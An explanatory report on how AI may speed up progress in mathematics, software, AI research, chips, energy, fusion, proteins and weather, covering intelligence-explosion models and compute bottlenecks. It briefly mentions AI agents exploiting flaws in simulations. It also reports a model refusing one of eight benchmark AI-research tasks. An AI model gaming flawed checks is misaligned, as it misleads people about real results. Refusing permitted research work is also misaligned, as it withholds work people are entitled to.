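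Machine-checked proofs vary enormously in how much computing they need. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. A week before the general proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, another project used Lean to check the hypothesis for zeros up to a height of 100 million. The check took 240 million lines of code and over 240,000 processor hours on a supercomputer, as theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on the social network Mathstodon. In mathematics, a better idea can replace almost any amount of calculation. Alpöge's original proof covers every height with about a fourteenth as many lines.

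### What fast mathematics does for technology

A major theorem can have almost no immediate practical effect. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* refuted two standard assumptions of theoretical computer science. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. A simple method takes about *n*² steps, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent of 2. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and researchers had assumed that its exponent of 3 could not be lowered either. Many other results rest on these assumptions. For example, a fast way to decide whether one polygon fits inside another would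 also give a fast way to solve 3SUM, so researchers assumed that the polygon problem had no fast solution.

The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest paths. For 3SUM, this divides the number of steps by *n* to the power 0.0008, which saves about 1.1 percent on a list of a million numbers. Halving the work would take a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. For shortest paths, the saving on a network of a million points is about 0.7 percent. These figures ignore each method's fixed overhead, which could easily cancel such a small gain. Overhead can keep theoretical improvements out of practical use for a long time. Theorists have brought the exponent for matrix multiplication down from 3 to about 2.37, but practical software still uses simpler methods with higher exponents because they have far less overhead.

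Some algorithms are useful immediately. The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, cut the work of splitting a signal into frequencies from about *n*² steps to about *n* log *n*. For a million data points, that reduces the number of steps by a factor of roughly 50,000, and engineers quickly adopted it. AI might find more algorithms like this, but a problem's fame is a poor predictor of whether solving it will produce one.

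The Riemann hypothesis had some of its practical effect before anyone proved it, because people could act as if it were true. Encryption software has to find large prime numbers. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a quick test for primes that never makes a mistake if a generalised form of the hypothesis holds. Alpöge's proof covers that form, so the test is now known to be always correct. But programmers have long used a randomised version, and they can make its chance of error smaller than the chance of a hardware fault. By contrast, a fast method for factoring large numbers could break widely used encryption within days.

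Even a correct proof about a model of a physical system doesn't show that the model matches the world. The Navier–Stokes proof is about equations, and engineers who use those equations to design aircraft still rely on approximate simulations and wind tunnels. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that simulations are often crude approximations, and that AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit the simulations' flaws. They expect fields with computational checks to advance faster than the rest, while easily generated ideas accumulate elsewhere until they can be physically tested.

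Better mathematics could still shorten those tests, for example by making simulations accurate enough to rule out bad designs or by getting more information from each experiment. Mathematics improves technology fastest through software, because a better algorithm can run on existing computers as soon as someone writes the code.

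## Software and AI research

Software engineers, like mathematicians, can test most of their ideas on a computer. When a programmer changes a sorting routine, a test suite can run it on thousands of lists and check within seconds whether each came out in order. The work needs no laboratory, and most programs need no regulator's approval. But a test suite is a weaker check than a Lean proof, which can cover every possible list. The suite includes only the cases someone thought of, so a program can pass every test and still fail in use.

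AI research is also software work, but its results are harder to check. A test can confirm that a new training method runs without errors, but researchers have to train a model with it to learn whether it produces a more capable one. That takes chips, electricity and time. A small trial may take hours. A full training run at a leading company can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

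Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers already rely less on such text in mathematics and coding, where models can learn from their own checked attempts, such as Lean proofs. Producing and checking these attempts takes computing power, so the supply of data depends partly on the supply of computing power.

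### How better AI improves AI

AI improves when developers use more computing power or better software. Software here includes algorithms, training data and scaffolding, the program around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if hardware stayed fixed and AI systems did all the research on software. The systems would find improvements that made them better at research, then use their improved abilities to find more. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately. An intelligence explosion, meaning years of AI progress in months or less, could therefore begin in software.

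The loop uses computing power to run the AI researchers, run their experiments and train the next model. Companies could probably run plenty of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. If each researcher used that many tokens a day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though this estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power than today's models, and that no computing power goes to customers.

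More researchers would help less and less if ideas became harder to find. Chan and colleagues model this with software quality *A* and research labour *E*:

growth of *A* per unit of time = *A*¹⁻ᵝ × *E*ᵏ

Here *k* measures how much extra labour helps and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After full automation, labour grows in proportion to *A*, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if *k* is larger than β and fades if *k* is smaller.

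Ho and Whitfill estimate that the ratio *k*/β is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. With their average values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. But for two of the three areas, the 90 percent interval includes ratios below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from the added computing power. And the equation has no term for experiments, so the 17-month figure holds only if computing power never limits progress.

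### What AI has done so far

AI systems wrote more than 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Engineers there were producing eight times as many lines of code a day as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 employees in the company's research teams, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, as with no AI. Neither the line count nor the poll measures how much faster the models themselves were improving.

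METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

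The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

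Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so messier work may have sped up less.

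A doubling is also the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress in Anthropic's safety policy, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's findings show the company has already reached it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

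METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not explain the change. But companies also use chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more chips to test their ideas. In his model, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, so doubling labour alone speeds up progress 1.46x, while doubling both speeds it up 2x. Counting the extra chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. If that is right, better and cheaper thinking alone would have sped up Anthropic's progress by less than 1.5x.

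### Judgement and computing power

A good researcher wastes fewer experiments, which saves computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this saving on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. A human expert or an AI model chose the experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI coding agent wrote and ran the code in every case, so a model could not do better just by being a better programmer. Each attempt used one Nvidia H100 chip and ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

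The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each task, without AI help in planning, and the best attempt was the baseline. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a given score and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the expert's efficiency, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and an attempt cost about a thirtieth as much. Claude refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone barely changes the result.

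The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, relative to the experts' scores, have doubled about every 15 months since 2023, without accelerating. AI is improving much faster at reaching a good result with few experiments than at finding a better result.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and scores that a program could calculate, which probably favours AI. The experiments also used very little compute. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁰ in 40 hours. Training a leading model takes up to a million times as many.

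Training frontier models has taken less compute than many outsiders had assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on LessWrong. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, yet calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

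A company may need relatively little computing power to train a model once it has found a good method, but far more to find the method. Kaplan's figures show that better algorithms can replace a great deal of training compute, but they don't show that researchers could have found those algorithms with fewer chips. The algorithms' contribution is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, different statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress almost tenfold, and much of the progress may come from better data.

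### The dispute over compute

How much a million AI researchers would help a company that kept its existing chips depends on how easily labour can substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu estimate this elasticity at either 2.58 or near zero, depending on what they assume about the size of experiments. The higher estimate comes from treating an experiment as a fixed amount of computing, so a company with 100 times the computing power can run 100 times as many. The lower one comes from assuming that useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, so if those runs also become 100 times as large, the company can run no more experiments than before. In the equal-weights formula for thinking and experiments, 100 times as much thinking makes research about 35 times faster under the higher estimate and no faster under the lower one.

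How much automation would speed up AI research depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. They already make some useful predictions from very small ones, but some methods work much better at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by 1.1x in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by 4x in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher with TasteVal's budget would see only the 10 percent gain and might reasonably drop the method.

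Davidson had already argued that bottlenecks would be weaker in AI research than in the rest of the economy. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, he adds that doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments. A sceptic can reply that companies use the extra efficiency to train more capable models, so if an experiment has to be, say, 1 percent of the size of the largest run, it still needs as many chips as before. Chan and colleagues say that greater efficiency does not by itself remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic case, because it benefits experiments and full training runs alike.

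Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. Fewer experiments near that size are therefore possible, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue with fixed hardware, because some of the improvement may have come from methods that helped only as computing power grew.

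Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which implies a maximum speed-up of at least 32x. At these values, limited computing power would barely slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion but could stop it later. In his 2025 post, he gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements alone could, in less than a year, have the same effect as multiplying training compute by at least 100,000.

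One commenter on the post objected to how both sides use the formula. In the commenter's example, a company has all its present chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical employee. With a fairly low elasticity, the formula would imply that billions of superintelligences could make progress only about four times as fast as Bob. But existing companies with ordinary employees already progress far more than four times as fast as Bob would. The ceiling depends on whether a company starts out short of researchers or short of chips, and forecasters usually assume without evidence that the two are in balance.

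Even with unlimited chips, each cycle of AI improving AI takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this the generation time. It can be seconds for an AI system that redesigns its own scaffolding, months for a better way to train models and decades for a successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines. If the first cycle took two years and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into four years. Ord proves that capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the generation time reaches a minimum, growth can still be very fast, but Ord thinks it would probably settle into a steady exponential and then level off.

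Training time could set a minimum on the time between new models. Chan and colleagues project that at ten times today's pace, software efficiency would double about every two weeks. If a new model still took three months to train, it would have to be about 100 times as efficient as its predecessor, compared with 1.6 times at today's pace. Companies could avoid such large jumps by improving each model repeatedly after its main training run, or by using more efficient methods to shorten the run, but nobody knows how much either would help.

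### Measurements that could settle the dispute

The most direct experiment would keep computing power fixed and vary only the amount of thinking. A company could give several teams the same computing budget but different numbers of AI researchers, such as 10, 100 and 1,000, then compare their progress after a few months. If the largest team were far ahead, thinking would be replacing experiments. If the teams finished close together, either computing power would be the bottleneck or the researchers would be duplicating one another's work. Giving some teams better researchers instead of more of them would help distinguish these two explanations.

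Companies could also repeat TasteVal's tasks with 4,000 or 400,000 chip-hours, because an AI system that saves half the computing in a small experiment may save much less when a single training run uses most of the budget. Companies could record how well small trials predict each new method's benefit in a full-size model, which would help decide between Whitfill and Wu's two ways of counting experiments.

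Much of the useful data exists only inside AI companies. Davidson has asked them to publish more about how they measure algorithmic progress. He guesses that they usually compare methods every few months, and that training runs don't grow enough in that time to distort the comparison much. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and Ord wants them to report generation times.

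Anthropic has started to release some data on how it allocates computing power and how much of its research AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This shows rapid automation, but measuring how much automation sped up the research would require data on progress and research compute over the same months.

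### Software that has to wait

AI can speed up programming without speeding up tests that happen outside the computer. A company might have a working rewrite of a reading app in an afternoon, but it would still have to wait until the end of the school year to find out whether children who used the app read better by then.

Safety-critical software has to satisfy regulators as well. In March 2019 regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes in which its flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing announced in May that it had finished an update, but further testing found another problem. The American regulator did not allow the aircraft to fly again until November 2020, after changes to the software, wiring and pilot training. Better AI might have found the later problem sooner and written much of the safety paperwork, but regulators would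 still have wanted test flights and pilots would have needed training.

Software that controls a machine also depends on how accurately engineers can simulate the machine. Engineers can test a car's braking software in millions of simulated stops overnight, but the simulation may not accurately model how worn tyres grip wet leaves, so they also test real cars on roads. Programmers can start writing software for a new chip before it exists by using a simulated version, but the simulation runs far more slowly than the chip will, and some faults appear only when the first chips arrive from the factory.

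## Chips, data centres and power plants

Chip designers do nearly all their work on computers, but they can't run a new chip until a factory has made it. One trip through the factory takes several months, and a new factory takes years to build. AI companies care more about when they can buy hundreds of thousands of a new chip than about when the first copy works in a laboratory, and buying at that scale also depends on memory, buildings and electricity.

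### From a design to a working chip

Engineers describe what the chip should do in code, and software converts the description into a layout of billions of transistors and wires. Other engineers simulate the circuit to find mistakes, which is called verification and often takes more work than the design. Rough durations for an advanced chip are:

| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Design and verification | 1.5 to 3 years |
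| Making the masks, the plates that carry the pattern of each layer | several weeks |
| Fabrication on silicon wafers | 3 to 5 months |
| Packaging and final testing | about 6 weeks |

Fabricating a chip takes more than a thousand steps. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the surface, add new material and start again. Each layer sits on the one below, so the factory can't make the layers in parallel.

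But a wafer spends much of those months waiting for the next machine. The most advanced lithography machines, which project the patterns, cost more than $350 million each, so factories keep them busy. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals, the average time for a step, including the wait, equals the processing time divided by 1 − *u*, where *u* is the share of time the machine is busy. A one-hour step takes ten hours if the machine is busy 90 percent of the time and five hours if it is busy 80 percent. Real factories are much less random, but they face the same trade-off between keeping machines busy and finishing wafers quickly. They already let urgent wafers jump the queue, which makes other wafers wait longer.

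A design mistake adds months because the corrected chip has to go through the factory too. In a 2024 survey for Siemens, which sells chip-design software, only about one in seven custom-chip projects avoided a second version. Suppose that a chip takes two years to design and each version takes seven months to make. The first version has a fault and the second works. A large batch from the same masks then takes another six months, for a total of 44 months. Instant design would reduce this to 20 months, a speed-up of 2.2x. If AI also caught the fault before the first version went to the factory, the total would fall to 13 months, a speed-up of 3.4x.

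AI already does some chip design. Google has used its AlphaChip system to arrange the large blocks of circuitry on several generations of its AI chips, and says the system does in hours what took people weeks or months. Critics dispute whether AlphaChip is better than good commercial software. Arranging the blocks is only one of the steps covered by the first row of the table.

### Factories, data centres and power plants

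TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021. In 2023 it announced a delay, which it blamed on a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and volume production started in late 2024. A TSMC factory in Japan that makes less advanced chips took about two years and eight months from the start of construction to volume production. In March 2025 TSMC said its plans for Arizona, which include six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, would cost $165 billion.

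A data centre usually takes two or three years to build, but a company in a hurry can do it much faster. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, says it built its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis in 122 days. It started with an empty factory building and brought in gas turbines on trailers instead of waiting for a full grid connection. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 had the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 and twice as much by the following February. A leading AI data centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity, including the chips.

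Build times vary more for power plants. A solar farm can take a year or two to build, and a large gas plant can take about three years once the turbines are available. Georgia Power and its partners applied for a licence for two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in 2008, received it in 2012, and began running one reactor commercially in 2023 and the other in 2024. The project cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Chinese companies often build a reactor in five to seven years, so most of Vogtle's delay had causes other than physical limits.

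### Three feedback loops

These delays matter for AI itself. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a software loop, in which AI does the research that improves AI, and two other feedback loops that depend on new chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research now done by companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and the lithography machine maker ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories.

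| Loop | Time lag | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | about 50% | about a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | months to adapt factories, then many months to make a stock of chips | about 65% | about a millionfold |
| Chip production | years to build factories | about 80% | about 100,000-fold on Earth |

The chances are rough guesses about each loop by itself, after full automation, and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The last column shows how much each loop could increase effective computing power before reaching physical limits.

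A loop with a longer lag needs a larger gain per cycle to grow at the same rate. To double effective computing power every year, the software loop would need a 19 percent gain every three months, while a loop that waits three years for each generation of factories would need an eightfold gain per generation. Investors can pay for eight factories at once, but suppliers would then have to deliver eight factories' worth of lithography machines.

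Forethought considers progress in a loop likely to accelerate if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. In the past, doubling all the inputs to hardware research produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Those inputs included laboratories and test wafers as well as thinking, and AI would directly increase only the thinking. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is 1, doubling the thinking alone still more than doubles the output as long as thinking has a weight above one fifth. If the elasticity is well below 1, the loop may accelerate at first and then stall for lack of experiments.

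The lags also differ within a loop. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design immediately, but ASML must build and install a new kind of lithography machine before anyone can use it. Forethought therefore expects the quickest parts to improve first and then help speed up the slower ones. In its most rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI cuts the time needed to make chips and build factories. If software instead stalls after a gain of about a thousandfold, the chip loops start slowly and accelerate later. Which scenario is more likely depends partly on whether better AI can shorten construction.

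### What limits computing power now

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of 2.5 times a year, down from roughly six times in 2023. AI models improved greatly over the same period, but the slowdown is poor evidence about whether they help to make chips, because the 2023 figure reflected a rush to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT. The record for computing power at a single site has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024.

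Memory is one of the tightest limits. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that supply data very quickly. Each gigabyte takes about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. A leading AI chip system had less than 150 gigabytes in 2023, and manufacturers plan systems with more than 1,000 by 2027. Memory stocks fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' supply a year later. The International Energy Agency expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). A new memory factory takes about two years to start production, so a company that started building one in early 2026 could not relieve the shortage much sooner.

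Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.5 percent of the world's total. The IEA had projected 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, and its November 2026 outlook raised that to roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The outlook also counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) describes power grids, not chips, as the real bottleneck. The bottleneck probably varies by place and year, since one company may have a grid connection but too little memory while another has chips it can't power.

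Electrical equipment is scarce too. Buyers wait two to three years for a transformer and about five for a gas turbine, and in many places a grid connection takes five to ten years. Some developers want to avoid the grid by generating power on site. They have proposed about 70 gigawatts of capacity but had only 5.6 gigawatts under construction in spring 2026, according to the newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in*. A data centre that relies on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses, in case a turbine fails or demand jumps. On-site plants therefore add to the queue for gas turbines. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025.

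### Fusion and the need for a test machine

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atoms. Researchers can simulate a reactor indefinitely, but nobody knows how well it works until someone builds it. Definitions of success also vary. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a pellet hit with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the result was a scientific milestone but far from what a power plant would need.

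AI has been most useful for controlling the plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion happens. In a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine, magnets have to hold the plasma away from the walls. In work published in 2022, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained an AI controller in simulation, then used it to operate all 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak. The controller adjusted the coils thousands of times a second and held the plasma in several shapes. But the experiment relied on an existing tokamak, which first ran in 1992.

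Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts company, is building a tokamak called SPARC, which is supposed to produce more fusion power than the plasma absorbs as heat. When work on the site began in 2021, the company planned to run the machine in 2025. In January 2026 it installed the first of 18 main magnets, each weighing about 24 tonnes. It said then that it expected to install the rest by the end of the summer and produce its first plasma in 2027. The company is working with DeepMind on simulation and control, and with Nvidia and Siemens on a detailed virtual copy of the machine.

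Such tools could make SPARC's early experiments more productive. Operators could try thousands of settings in simulation and test the most promising ones on the real machine. They could also avoid some of the sudden losses of control that damage a tokamak. But the simulation may be wrong about plasmas hotter and denser than those in the data it was built on, and only measurements from a machine like SPARC can correct it.

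The company plans to follow SPARC with a power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. If each machine takes six years to build and the second has to wait for results from the first, two generations take at least 12 years, however quickly AI designs them. Builders can save time by starting the second machine before those results arrive, but they risk wasting money on a bad design. Helion, a company in Washington state that uses a different method, began work on the site of its first power plant in July 2025, before its prototype had generated any electricity.

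### Which delays AI could shorten

Some delays come from physical processes, but clever tests can shorten a few of these. A chip should last for years, and manufacturers can't wait years to find out whether it does. Instead they run it hot. Many kinds of wear speed up with temperature by a factor of

exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

where *T*₁ is the normal temperature and *T*₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *E* is the energy needed to set off the wear. With a typical *E* of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125 °C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C. A test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, then stands for almost nine years of use. The method works only if engineers know what causes the wear and heat doesn't introduce new kinds of failure. AI could help with both, and find other tests of this kind.

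Neutrons from a fusion reaction gradually damage the reactor's walls, and no existing machine produces enough neutrons of the right energy to reproduce years of that damage within months. An accelerator under construction near Granada, Spain, should help once it is finished.

Supply-chain delays are different because buyers spend most of the wait in a queue. A gas turbine may take five years to arrive, mainly because the manufacturer already has orders for several years' output. The manufacturer may hesitate to expand in case the AI boom ends before a new factory pays for itself. AI could help existing factories produce more, for example by predicting breakdowns or reducing the number of faulty parts. It could also help buyers manage without the scarce part. Better software gets more work out of the same chips and memory, and that gain can reach every data centre in days. But once factories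 are running at full capacity, a large increase in output requires new factories, which need construction workers, machine tools and investors willing to take the risk.

Permits and grid connections look easier to speed up, because much of the work is paperwork and simulation. Before connecting a large data centre, a grid operator has to run simulations to check whether the grid can carry the extra load and what upgrades it would need. AI could prepare the application and run many of these simulations in hours. Google and PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, are developing AI tools for connection requests.

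Faster paperwork could also make the queue longer. In Texas, requests to connect large users of electricity, mostly data centres, rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 gigawatts, and developers will never build many of the projects in the queue. If AI makes applications almost free to prepare, grid operators may receive even more speculative ones. Some operators now ask for larger deposits or give priority to projects that are ready to build. Others offer a quicker connection to data centres that agree to cut their use when the grid is under strain. None of these changes requires better AI, though it could help a data centre decide which computations to postpone.

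Where the electricity network is full, someone must still build a power line after approval, and people along the route may object. Local opposition and other disputes blocked or delayed 20 American data centre projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. AI can draft a reply to every objection overnight, but residents may still want a hearing, and a court may take a year to rule on a dispute over their right to one.

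## Protein structure, weather and other fields with large datasets

Someone with a new method for predicting the shapes of proteins can test it in an afternoon, while a chip designer has to wait months to find out whether a new chip works. The protein test is fast because other scientists have spent more than 50 years measuring the shapes of proteins and putting them in a public database. Each measurement may have taken months or years, but anyone can now check a prediction against it in seconds.

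This suggests that AI will first transform the sciences that already have large, well-organised datasets. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, observes that the clearest breakthroughs so far have mostly been in these fields, not in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models. The best-known example is protein structure.

### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

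A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read its amino acid sequence cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape is much harder. They may have to grow the protein into a crystal and fire X-rays at it, or freeze it and photograph it with an electron microscope.

Scientists founded the Protein Data Bank in 1971 to share these measurements. Crystallographers later insisted that their colleagues deposit the coordinates of each new structure there, according to Ewan Birney of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, in *AlphaFold: where will the next AI breakthrough come from?* Entries listed their atoms in a standard layout, so a program that could read one entry could read the others. By 2021 scientists had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions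 of known sequences.

The field also had a fair test in CASP, a contest held since 1994. Teams receive the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, so they cannot train a model on the answers. Independent assessors then compare the teams' predictions with the laboratory measurements. Predictions improved slowly until 2016, and teams still could not accurately predict the structures of the hardest proteins, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*.

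DeepMind's AlphaFold made large gains in 2018, and a new version won easily in 2020. The redesigned version's median error was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*).

AlphaFold starts by searching databases for related sequences, mostly the same protein in other species, and lines them up in a table with one row per sequence. The table contains clues about the protein's shape, because two positions that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, even if they are far apart on the chain. For example, if a mutation makes one amino acid larger, the protein may work only if the one it touches becomes smaller.

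A second table has an entry for every pair of positions, representing how the two relate in space. The network updates the two tables repeatedly, using each to correct the other. It also processes positions in threes, because the distances between them have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A cannot be more than 10 from C. The last part of the network treats each amino acid as a rigid piece and moves all the pieces into place. AlphaFold then feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it, and estimates how reliable each part of the structure is.

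The developers trained AlphaFold on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, and also found a way to use sequences that had none. They used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network on these and the measured structures. This made the new network considerably more accurate. AlphaFold therefore depended on a modest number of expensive measurements and a much larger number of cheap sequences.

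DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and over three million researchers have used them, according to Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) in *AlphaFold: Five years of impact*. They estimate that the equivalent laboratory work would have taken hundreds of millions of years. That is a poor measure of the speed-up, because biologists would never have measured most of those proteins. They also cite an analysis in which the Innovation Growth Lab found that researchers who use AlphaFold submit over 40 percent more new experimental structures. This may be partly because productive laboratories adopt new tools early. But a predicted shape also helps scientists interpret their X-ray data, so better predictions can make experiments more worthwhile.

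### What AlphaFold does not predict

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that laboratory structures covered 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins, and that AlphaFold raised the share with a confident structure to 58 percent. Much of the remainder is probably floppy, with no fixed shape. Many proteins have such regions. According to IFP, an American think tank that works on science policy, these regions can interact with other molecules in important ways, and AlphaFold reveals nothing about those interactions.

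IFP also says AlphaFold works only on proteins similar to those in its training data. Jumper and colleagues report high accuracy even where no similar structure was known, including on a chain of 2,180 amino acids. Both could be partly right if a protein with a new overall shape contains smaller pieces that occur in known structures.

AlphaFold usually predicts one shape for a protein, but many proteins switch between several as they work. The newer AlphaFold 3 can predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs, but it can't predict what a drug will do in a patient.

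### Weather

Conventional weather forecasts simulate the physics of the atmosphere. A computer divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes, applies the equations of fluid flow and heat to each one, and calculates the weather forward a few minutes at a time. This method extended reliable forecasts from one day to seven, according to Du in *The Scientist and the Simulator*.

It also produced the dataset that AI needed. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps in space and time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) filled them by running a modern forecasting model over past decades and correcting it with each day's observations. The result, called ERA5, is an hourly record of the whole atmosphere since 1940.

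DeepMind trained GraphCast on this record. The model takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses each prediction as input for the next, so 40 steps give a ten-day forecast. In 2023 its forecasts were more accurate than ECMWF's conventional ones and took less than a minute on one chip, instead of hours on a supercomputer.

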